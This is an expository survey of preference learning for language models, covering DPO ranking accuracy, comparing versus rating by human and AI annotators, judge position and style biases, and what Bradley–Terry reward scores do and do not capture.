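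This happens because DPO scores each completion by how much its log probability has changed from the reference model's. Suppose that in the earlier triplet the reference gave the winner a log probability of −60 and the loser −50, and training has changed these to −58 and −51. The DPO margin is positive, as intended, but the loser is still about 1,100 times as probable as the winner.

Chen and colleagues calculated how low the DPO loss on a pair must be for the policy to rank the pair correctly. If the reference model gives the losing response a log probability $c$ higher than the winning one, the loss must be at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$.

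| Loser's lead under the reference, $c$ | Loss needed with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 0.0067 |

The loss can therefore fall a long way while wrongly ordered pairs stay wrongly ordered. Chen and colleagues trained three models of different sizes on Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked the order of the training pairs. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time the model did best on validation data. It mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order.

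Even perfect training would leave some pairs the wrong way round. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the winner, the best policy under the DPO or RLHF objective satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the last term is 11, which is enough to overturn a lead of 10 for the loser but not a lead of 20, because the penalty for moving away from the reference outweighs a moderate preference.

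Chen and colleagues estimated that perfect training would give the four models ranking accuracies of 93% to 99%, taking the median over a range of $\beta$ settings, or 73% to 98% per token. These estimates are probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as near certainty and a few raters can agree by chance. But the gap between 42% and 99% is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

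### Whether a policy needs to rank well

Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than the accuracy of DPO's score, because users receive samples from $\pi$, not from the ratio of $\pi$ to the reference. But a user's chance of getting a good answer depends on the total probability of all the good answers, not on which of two strings is more probable. Suppose a policy can phrase a good answer in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.05%, and has one short bad answer with a probability of 1%. The bad answer is more probable than any single good one, so the ranking accuracy on these pairs is zero, even though the policy gives a good answer 50 times as often as the bad one.

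Chen and colleagues acknowledge that high ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee good writing either, and they don't recommend it as a measure of quality. In their experiments with the Pythia model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. As the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model learned before preference training. Others have observed DPO lowering the probabilities of both the winning and losing responses, which moves probability to text outside the dataset.

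Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they changed how strongly the reference model counts in the loss. With a weaker reference, the policy could fit the order of the training pairs more easily, but its ranking accuracy tracked win rate less closely.

Zhou and colleagues found that NDCG, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while they trained two small models with DRPO. They take this as support for optimizing NDCG, but it doesn't show that better ranking caused the better answers, because almost any measure of progress will correlate with win rate while a model is improving. Chen and colleagues' results suggest using new samples from the current policy, as LarPO does, because the order of old completions becomes a poorer guide to what the policy writes as the policy moves away from the reference model.

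## 2023 to 2026: New tests of comparing and rating on language model outputs

Most of the evidence that people compare more reliably than they rate dates from before 2020. Since then, language models have begun to write long answers that can differ in accuracy, tone and length at once, and AI models have taken over much of the annotation. Researchers have repeated the old tests under these conditions. People still agree somewhat more when they compare, although comparing can take far longer. In some tests, AI annotators judge better when they see two answers, but in others the second answer makes them easier to mislead.

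### People rating and comparing the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. People rated single answers from 1 to 7. Separately, they compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and could call them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s tie, and checked, for 500 pairs, whether the two methods gave the same result.

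| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods gave the same winner | 27.3% |
| Both methods gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One method gave a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The methods gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

The methods disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs, but about three-quarters of these disagreements involved a tie. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

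A match rate of 41% is low, since two unrelated sets of labels with these shares of wins and ties would match on 33% of pairs. But the people in this study also often disagreed with one another. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority view of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring, ratings and comparisons agree 63% of the time, and chance would give about 55% in both cases. Switching between rating and comparing therefore changed the labels about as much as switching people did, and much of the disagreement between the two methods may be ordinary noise on close calls.

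The conflicting pairs were indeed closer in quality than the others. The researchers also suggest that people attend to different features in the two tasks, but their examples conflict over which task favors dense answers. In one, people rated the denser answer higher but preferred the more accurate answer when comparing the two. In another, people who compared chose a dense answer over a dull one, while people who rated marked the dense answer down.

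### Translations, captions and paintings

WMT, the machine translation conference, had switched from rankings to ratings in 2017. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgement* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) returned to comparison with a more detailed task. Human annotators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two. They agreed with each other more in both side-by-side tasks than when they marked errors in single translations. All three methods gave stable rankings of the translation systems, so the choice of method matters more for labels on individual sentences than for system averages.

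A small experiment on image captions also favored comparing over rating. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people to rate how well ten captions fitted their images, and then to answer two sets of ten comparison questions. To measure agreement the same way for both methods, the researchers converted each person's ratings into comparisons and dropped the ties. Agreement by chance would be about 50% in each row.

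| Task | Agreement between two people | Average gap in known quality, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rating captions one at a time | 85% | 1.4 |
| Comparing captions of different images | 95% | 2.6 |
| Comparing captions of the same image | 90% | 1.2 |

The 95% figure is high largely because the captions in that set were far apart in quality, which made the questions easy. The same-image comparisons are a better test, because those captions were slightly closer in quality than the rated ones and people still agreed more. But each task had only ten questions, so one unusual question could account for the difference. Comparing took 9.5 seconds per question and rating took 10.2. The saving was small because people had to read two captions for each comparison.

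Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, ran a much larger test with trained specialists, but on images rather than text. Fifteen experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 50 paintings in their genre on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day rest, they compared 612 pairs, about half of those possible, and could declare ties.

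The researchers ranked the paintings by each expert's labels and correlated that ranking with the consensus of the expert's panel. The correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Strictness can't explain the gap, because a strict expert still rates some paintings above others. But the comparison rankings use many more judgments. With 612 pairs, each painting appears in about 24 comparisons per quality, and errors tend to cancel out over that many. Each painting gets only one rating from 1 to 5, which leaves many of the 50 paintings tied.

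A fairer calculation uses the same 612 pairs for both methods, with each expert's ratings converted into wins and ties. At least four of the five experts then agreed on 66% of pairs when they compared and 53% when they rated. After correction for chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the figures are 0.37 and 0.31. Comparing still produced slightly more agreement, but the experts had the advantage of having studied every painting before they compared them.

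The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, and the ratings took about 7. One expert's comparisons, which took roughly 7 hours, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Ratings from three experts, which took under an hour and a half in total, correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. The second figure is inflated because those three experts are most of the panel of five, but an organizer with a fixed budget could still reasonably choose ratings from more people.

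### Using both kinds of label

Comparisons give an order without saying whether even the best item is any good, and ratings can supply the missing level. Zhao and colleagues combined the two in three steps:

1. For each genre and quality, they chose up to six paintings on whose ratings the experts agreed closely, aiming for two each at the levels 2, 3 and 4. These are the anchors.
2. They fitted scores to the comparisons with an Elo-style procedure, pulling each anchor's score back toward its rated level after every pass through the data.
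3. They converted each score $q$ to the 1-to-5 scale with $1 + 4\,\sigma(aq + b)$, choosing $a$ and $b$ to fit the anchors.

The comparisons determine the order, and a few trustworthy ratings, used as anchors, set the scale. As a check, the researchers repeated the fit with Davidson's version of the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for ties. The two sets of final scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with the anchors and 0.28 without them, so the result doesn't depend much on the fitting method. This check can't confirm that the score levels are right, because both fits used the same anchors.

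In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) took a dataset of language model answers that people had already rated and had people compare the same answers, with written reasons for each choice. This let them train reward models on either kind of label with the answers held fixed. The best model of each kind did about equally well on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the comparisons did best, scoring 94.1%.

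### The order of the answers

AI annotators are cheap enough to make every comparison that a developer wants, but many of them favor an answer because of its position. A simple model adds a bonus $b$ for the first position:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{first wins})}{P(\text{second wins})} = s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{second}} + b.$$

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.4 in log odds, and the answer that comes first gets a bonus of 1. The judge then picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 35% of the time when A comes second. Randomizing the order stops the bonus from favoring either answer on average, but each single label remains unreliable. Averaging A's log odds from both orders, 1.4 and −0.6, cancels the bonus exactly and gives 0.4.

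Averaging requires access to the judge's probabilities. In the model above, a judge that reports only its choice will change that choice when the order is swapped if the quality gap is smaller than the position bonus. Bansal and colleagues counted such reversals as ties when they used GPT-3.5-Turbo as an annotator, so a tie may reflect a strong position bias rather than two equally good answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo had ties on 47% of its comparisons, against 31% for people.

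GPT-3.5-Turbo's separate ratings produced even more ties, 57%, because it gave most answers a 5 or a 6. Across 42,000 pairs, its ratings and comparisons matched 42% of the time, compared with the 38% expected if they were unrelated. They had opposite winners in 8.9% of pairs, a smaller share than for people, mainly because the model picked a winner less often.

Judging both orders also doubles the number of readings, whereas separate scores have no order to correct for.

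AI comparisons can also be inconsistent in ways that swapping the order doesn't fix. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues varied the order and still found circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. These appeared in 10.8% of UltraFeedback samples for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The painting experts' rates ranged from 0.1% to 4.5% of triples.

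The researchers also had the same models rank three answers, A, B and C, and then replaced C with D. According to Luce's choice axiom, changing this irrelevant alternative shouldn't affect how A fares against B. But it reversed the order of A and B in 7% to 11% of cases when D came last in the prompt, and in 14% to 17% when D came first.

### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

Swapping the order of two answers does not remove a judge's bias toward style, because the style moves with the answer. Tripathi and colleagues measured this bias in four open models used as judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with more than 70 billion. The answers came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. Each judge first chose between two answers, seeing them in both orders. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, with instructions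 to keep its facts and mistakes, after which the judge chose again.

Rewriting the losing answer made it win in about 35% of comparisons. When the judges instead scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, it did so in only 9% of cases. The results were similar for all three styles, and the larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones. Some reversals may come from rewording alone, and a rewrite can make an answer clearer as well as more assertive, so 35% may overstate the effect of style.

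A second experiment avoided the question of whether a rewrite improves an answer. The researchers wrote 400 prompts with formatting rules that software can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only those rules, so two answers that followed every rule and differed only in style should have tied. The judges gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of such pairs when they saw the answers separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases when they compared the answers directly, although the instructions allowed ties.

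Using style to break ties between equally good answers biases a training set, because the tie-breaks all lean the same way. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of triplets, but a consistent preference for assertive answers trains the reward model to score them higher.

Separate scores could be stable because they are insensitive, since a judge that gave every answer the same score would also never change its verdict. Tripathi and colleagues tested for this by having the two larger judges evaluate pairs containing an answer that followed all the rules and an assertive one that broke one, two or three of them. Separate scores identified the better answer about as often as they had before the worse answer was rewritten to be assertive. Direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules.

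This weakness can raise a model's position in public rankings. When the researchers made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on scores.

These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected by style. The team left out GPT models, partly because their strong position bias was hard to correct without access to their probabilities. Not every set of comparisons favors long answers. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between winning and losing answers, whether people or GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the winners. However, they had limited the answers to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for padding.

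### Where AI annotators judge better with two answers in view

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) found a large benefit from showing a judge two answers together. Their dataset has 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties, each with two AI-written answers. Annotators from the relevant regions graded each answer from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities, such as fluency or local accuracy. Eight AI judges then used the same written criteria to grade the answers in a test set of about 1,770 pairs.

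The researchers changed only what a judge could see. The judges gave only grades, and the researchers used these to work out wins, losses and ties. The table shows averages over the eight judges. Its middle column is macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the five grades equal weight.

| What the judge saw | Match with human grades | Correct win, loss or tie |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 26.5% | 41.5% |
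| One answer and three graded examples | 30.6% | 41.7% |
| Both answers | 35.9% | 56.8% |

Random guessing among the three outcomes would be right 33% of the time. Showing judges a second, ungraded answer helped more than showing them three graded examples. Removing the written criteria lowered macro-F1 by about 4 points for judges who saw one answer, but by only about 1 point for those who saw both. A second answer and written criteria may therefore serve partly the same purpose, by giving the judge something to measure against.

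The human annotators also saw both answers when they graded. Some of the gain could therefore come from the judges that saw both answers working under the same conditions as the annotators they were supposed to match. *MENLO* supports showing a judge two answers, but it doesn't test whether the judge should then say which is better or grade each one.

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on a narrower question. They wanted to train a model to vary its approach to personal problems, comforting some people and challenging others, as human advisers on Reddit do. This required measuring how closely a reply's approach matched that of a human reply to the same problem. Two AI judges, Gemma and Qwen, assessed six replies to each of 300 problems. In one version, the judges scored the approach of each reply and the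 human reply separately, and the researchers subtracted one score from the other. In the other version, the judges saw the two replies together, in both orders, and scored the difference directly.

Within each problem, the two judges' results correlated at 0.71 for direct comparisons and 0.36 for separate scores. The Spearman–Brown formula translates this into cost. If single judgments correlate at $r$, reaching a reliability of $R$ takes an average over

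$$k = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

judgments. For a reliability of 0.8, that is 1.6 direct comparisons or about 7 separate scores.

The difference was even larger in the finished training pairs. Kumar and colleagues built pairs from one judge's labels, kept only those with a clear margin, and had the other judge check which reply was closer to the human one. The other judge confirmed 87% to 90% of the pairs built from direct comparisons, but only 47% to 53% of those built from separate scores, no better than chance.

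The question behind these figures was about similarity to a reference, not which reply was better. That question is a comparison by nature, and separate scoring had to answer it by subtracting one noisy score from another. When the same two judges scored the quality of replies separately, their scores correlated at 0.59 among replies from one model and 0.78 between models. Separate scores can evidently work well when the question is about a single answer.

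Showing two answers side by side makes their differences easier to see, whether or not those differences matter. The answers in *MENLO* often differed in quality, and seeing a second answer helped the judges notice. Tripathi and colleagues constructed pairs in which the most visible difference was irrelevant or misleading, and comparing the answers drew the judges' attention to that difference.

### Agreement on the wrong feature

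Most of the human studies measure reliability, which is whether annotators repeat their own labels or agree with one another. Validity is whether the label reflects the quality the developer wants to measure. Comparing two answers removes the effect of a rater's general strictness, but not the effect of a preference for one answer's style.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 points, and each annotator's perception of each answer has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A wins 76% of the time, and two annotators agree 64% of the time. Now suppose B is written in a confident tone that every annotator likes, which adds 1 point to its perceived quality. B now seems better by 0.5 points and wins 76% of the time, while two annotators still agree 64% of the time. Adding more annotators would only make the majority more likely to pick the worse answer.

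A developer can check for this problem by comparing the labels with something other than another annotator's opinion, as Tripathi and colleagues did with formatting rules. Open-ended answers often have no such check, so researchers have to use another set of judgments. Bansal and colleagues had to do this when they tested reward models trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model.

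When people compared answers, the base model's answers won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the reward model trained on ratings won 39.2%, and those picked by the one trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained model improved on the base model by 5 points and the comparison-trained model by 4.3. The researchers conclude that models do better when they are evaluated with the same kind of label they were trained on. The evidence for this is thin, because with 553 prompts the 0.7-point gap under ratings could easily be due to chance. But training on comparisons had a clear advantage only when people compared answers.

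AI judges can also agree on ordinary answers but disagree once a developer selects for high scores. When Kumar and colleagues used Gemma to pick the best of 64 replies, the gain in quality measured by Qwen was only 56% of the gain measured by Gemma. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a small model using rewards from an AI judge. Human and AI graders both rated the model as improved, but the AI graders' estimate of the gain was 0.6 higher.

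The wording of the question also matters. Kumar and colleagues had 159 people rank replies once by what the advice seeker would want now and once by what would help in the longer run. Their best trained model did about as well as the starting model on the first ranking and better on the second, although people also saw more potential for harm in its replies. Preference labels normally record what an annotator likes on reading an answer, so even perfectly consistent labels could fail to reflect whether the advice helps.

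### Labels without a settled preference

Reliability and validity both require that an annotator have a preference to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have none on the questions that matter most for AI values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people with no settled opinion on a political question answered it anyway, and that their answers were nearly random when an interviewer repeated the question months later.

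Some annotators work out a preference on the spot, and their answer can depend on how the question is asked. In experiments from 1971, people chose A over B but gave B a higher number. Ratings and comparisons of AI answers can conflict in the same way. Annotators can also be entirely consistent and still judge different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the question won't reveal the difference, because each of them will give the same answer again.

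One reply is that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for wavering. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference, and a model can learn from it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for people who weigh real considerations differently from one occasion to the next. They reject it when there is no preference behind the answers, and when the answers vary with something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order or wording of the options. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

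For evidence, they removed the annotators with the least consistent responses from two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. This reversed the majority view of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The averages therefore depend heavily on which annotators are included, though this doesn't show which average is closer to what people value.

Both datasets hold ratings, so these results don't count against comparisons in particular. Comparisons could have the same problem in a form that is harder to detect. Someone with no view may rate a harmless greeting 20 one day and 80 the next, and the swing is easy to spot. A forced choice between two answers always produces a winner, so a triplet from someone with no view looks like any other. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into the data, such as repeating some items in a later session,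 rewording others and randomizing the order.

### Choices in production

In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried both comparisons and ratings for a model that generates images, and chose ratings. They fine-tuned the same kind of vision–language model in two ways. One version learned from people's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The other learned to predict people's ratings from 1 to 5, and its reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If it gives 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the reward is 4.1.

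The team then trained the image generator with each reward model and judged that ratings led to better texture and fewer flaws. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in a rating, which records how good an image is as well as which of two is better. As evidence, they published sample images for three prompts. The result may reflect the annotators' instructions as much as the kind of label. One group rated images on visual quality and realism, while the other compared images and had to put faithfulness to the prompt first and visual appeal last.

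The training method also discards some of the information that the team valued. It generates a group of images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Adding a point to every image's reward therefore changes nothing, so training gives the generator no signal about whether the whole group was good or bad. Ratings could still help by capturing the differences in quality between images in a group more accurately.

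The *CharacterFlywheel* team also rewarded its chatbot with single scores, but took them from a reward model trained on comparisons.

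## 2024 to 2026: What a score learned from triplets does and does not tell

A reward model gives every completion a numerical score, although its training labels record only which of two completions was preferred. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, asked why this works when the comparisons are so sparse. A public leaderboard fitted the Bradley–Terry model to 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in about 26,000 on average. In reward modeling, the items compared are completions, and most appear in only one comparison.

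Estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. For 80,000 completions that is roughly 900,000, but if each completion appears once, there are only 40,000. Worse, no chain of comparisons links one pair to another, and every winner has a perfect record, so its best-fitting score is infinite. (Leaderboards have comparisons to spare. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, ranked models with about 7% to 22% of the usual evaluation budget by choosing which models to compare and on which prompts.)

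Reward modeling avoids the shortage by computing each score from features of the prompt and completion, rather than estimating each score separately. A comparison of two apple recipes therefore also affects the scores of other clear, practical answers. If the score were a weighted sum of 100 features, the 40,000 comparisons would be used to estimate only 100 weights. Statisticians have fitted Bradley–Terry models this way since 1973, for example by using facts about a sports team to predict its strength before it has played.

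Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network trained with the pairwise loss recovers the true gaps between scores as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the features are known in advance, that the reward changes smoothly with them, and that few preferences are close to certain. Like Thurstone's model, the proof assumes a fixed true value plus an error. Here the error is an annotator's personal bias, so the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. The result concerns very large samples and doesn't show that 40,000 comparisons are enough.

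### Getting only the order right

A developer needs only the order of several completions to pick the best one, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as scores of 1, 4 and 9. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks completions as the true reward does, and they argue that this is a more suitable goal than accurate win probabilities. Order consistency is enough for best-of-N, but reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight $\beta$.

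If only the order matters, an ordinary classifier will do. It treats the winner and the loser as two unrelated examples, one labeled "won" and the other "lost", with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-s(x, y_l)\big).$$

The log odds of winning then serve as the reward. Reward models can therefore be built with standard tools, such as collections of decision trees, without adapting them to pairs.

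The researchers compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They used existing "golden" reward models as simulated annotators and added labeling errors, which were more likely when two completions had similar scores. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 completions, and the golden model scored the choice. The classifiers generally did better, and their results declined less as label errors increased, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

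Human labels are probably noisier than that. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which means each is wrong about 16% of the time if they make independent errors at the same rate. Real annotators also share biases, which the simulated errors did not include.

### Comparing answers to different questions

Neither method requires the two completions to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues proved that, under fairly general assumptions, pairs from different prompts have larger quality gaps on average, so annotators should label more of them correctly. In one of their examples, an annotator labels 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and 72.5% of pairs from different prompts if average quality varies as much between prompts as quality varies within a prompt.

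Cross-prompt pairs also produced better reward models in the simulations. They helped most when the two completions to a prompt were of similar quality, such as the middle two of ten. When the two were the best and worst of ten, cross-prompt pairs helped little but did no clear harm. Randomly sampled pairs had quality gaps close to those of the similar pairs, so the benefit could be common in practice.

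In the simulation, a comparison is easy whenever the gap is large. But a person may find it hard to say whether a poem about a goldfish is better than an explanation of a tax rule, however good or bad either one is. The golden models' comparisons of such pairs may also be unreliable, because training on same-prompt comparisons doesn't require a model to put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

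### The prompt-only term

Take any reward $r(x,y)$ and add an amount that depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x).$$

As with search scores, the shift cancels within each pair, so it doesn't change the training loss. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that a comparison with numerical ratings would penalize such a shift, but a pairwise loss does not.

In this invented example, $b(x)$ is −7 for the first prompt and −1 for the second.

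| Prompt | Completion | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert 5 miles to kilometers | A | 9 | 2 |
| Convert 5 miles to kilometers | B | 8 | 1 |
| Explain a clause in a lease | C | 5 | 4 |
| Explain a clause in a lease | D | 4 | 3 |

The scores put A above B and C above D, with the correct gap of 1 each time. The loss on each triplet is 0.31, the same as the true qualities would give. Yet a developer who kept every completion with a score above 2.5 would keep the two worst and discard the two best.

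The classifier's loss does change when the scores shift, but this doesn't solve the problem. With same-prompt pairs, each prompt has one winner and one loser, so the loss pushes their average score toward zero whether both completions are excellent or both are poor.

| Use of the scores | Can a prompt-only term change the result? |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of N completions to one prompt | No |
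| Comparing two policies' average scores on the same prompts | No |
| Finding the best policy in RLHF | No |
| Applying one quality threshold to all prompts | Yes |
| Selecting the best training examples from many prompts | Yes |
| Finding the prompts that a policy handles badly | Yes |

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how well reward model scores compare responses across prompts. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each and used six reward models to select the top 30% of all the responses. The selected sets had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. They then removed most of the prompt-level part of each score by subtracting the average score of 12 other responses to the same prompt. This kept every within-prompt ranking the same but lowered the quality of the selected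 sets by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

The raw scores therefore contained useful information about which prompts had good responses, even in models trained only on pairs. This is likely because features such as clarity raise the score in the same way for every prompt, which is also why sparse comparisons work. But the loss doesn't guarantee this. On a second dataset, people's average ratings hardly differed from prompt to prompt, yet differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores.

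Thresholds did not transfer well between the two datasets. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in part of the first dataset kept 46% to 60% in the second. The second dataset's responses came from other sources and may have been better, so some of this change may not be an error.

Ratings can help set the average score for each prompt, which comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on groups of rated responses, with or without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without the term ordered slightly more within-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower. Choosing between these models by pairwise accuracy, the usual test, would therefore favor the worse one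 for filtering data. In a preliminary test, however, better filtering did not measurably improve a policy trained on the filtered data.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes replacing the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. Training maximizes the chance that the winner's rating is higher than the loser's. If the winner gets a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 2 with probability 0.4, and the loser gets a 2 or a 1 with equal probability, that chance is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$.

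A fixed scale doesn't create a meaningful threshold by itself, because this training pushes winners toward the top and losers toward the bottom, even if both are good. The researchers therefore also labeled some completions "good", "normal" or "bad". These labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points and lowered it on a fourth by up to 2.4. The benchmarks mostly compare completions to the same prompt, so they hardly test whether a rating means the same thing from one prompt to the next.

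### When numerical labels already exist

The freedom to ignore $b(x)$ can also be an advantage. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Junghyun Lee and colleagues asked when a developer who already has numerical labels should train on differences between them. They assume that each label is the sum of a part the model can learn, $f(x,y)$, a disturbance $b(x)$ that affects every completion to a prompt equally, and random noise. An unusually strict grader for one prompt would be such a disturbance. The two methods minimize

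$$\sum_j \big(\hat f(x, y_j) - r_j\big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j<k} \Big(\big(\hat f(x, y_j) - \hat f(x, y_k)\big) - (r_j - r_k)\Big)^2,$$

summed over prompts. The first fits the labels themselves. In the second, $b(x)$ cancels out of $r_j - r_k$.

When the learner chooses from a finite set of functions, the guarantee for fitting the labels includes an error term that more data can't remove, because the learner may be unable to represent $b(x)$. The guarantee for training on differences has no such term. Lee and colleagues also constructed a case in which training on differences almost always finds the best completions while fitting the labels does not.

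For linear models, neither method is always better. Suppose that ordinary completions have a feature value of 1, the 2% that include a worked example have a value of 2, and the reward is the feature multiplied by an unknown weight whose true value is 1. Without any disturbance, the labels of ordinary completions average 1, so the weight can be estimated directly from them. The difference between two labels provides information about the weight only if exactly one of the completions has a worked example, which is true of about 4% of random pairs, so training on differences wastes most of the data.

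Now suppose that strict grading takes 2 points off every label. Ordinary completions get −1 and those with a worked example get 0. The weight that fits these labels best is −0.92, so the model ranks worked examples below ordinary answers. The differences still give the correct weight of 1. (Adding a constant to the model would fix this particular case, but it would not fully absorb deductions that varied from prompt to prompt.)

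Lee and colleagues found the same tradeoff in simulations. Fitting the labels did better with no disturbance and few informative pairs, but training on differences overtook it as the disturbance grew. They then trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations of its answers, with labels from three reward models. Training on differences led to significantly better choices on new prompts for all three reward models when there were at least 64 labeled completions per prompt. With 512, it reduced the shortfall from the best available completion by 10% to 24%.

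The experiment showed no such consistent advantage with two to nine completions per prompt, the range of most preference datasets. The theorems also cover squared differences between numerical labels, not the logistic loss on win–loss labels, which Lee and colleagues leave for future work. Still, the theorems help explain why earlier experiments disagreed about the value of pairing. They also show that $b(x)$ is a nuisance when a developer chooses among answers to one prompt, although it can be useful when choosing across prompts.

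### Preferences that run in a circle

All of this assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what happens when they don't. Training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, giving most weight to the kinds of pairs that are common in the data. Training on different pairs can therefore produce different scores even if preferences stay the same.

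More data doesn't remove the mismatch. In a simulation with 131,072 triplets, predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model's assumptions held and 6.6 points when they didn't. Pukdee and colleagues showed that the model always fits if the winner and loser are drawn independently for each prompt. Developers may break this condition when they make a winner by editing the loser.

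Circular preferences are the best-known violation. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested AI judges on long answers and found circles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, single judgments can also form circles by chance. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, single judgments of the three pairs form a circle 16% of the time, even though the underlying preferences are ordered. For three equally good answers, the rate is 25%. To refute the model, researchers would have to repeat the comparisons and show that the majority preferences form a circle.

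Several results suggest that many of the circles are noise. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o's judgments formed fewer circles than those of the weaker Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that removing the training data that led to circles made AI judges more consistent and brought their judgments closer to those of humans. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) kept the Bradley–Terry model and corrected labels that formed circles or gave them less weight.

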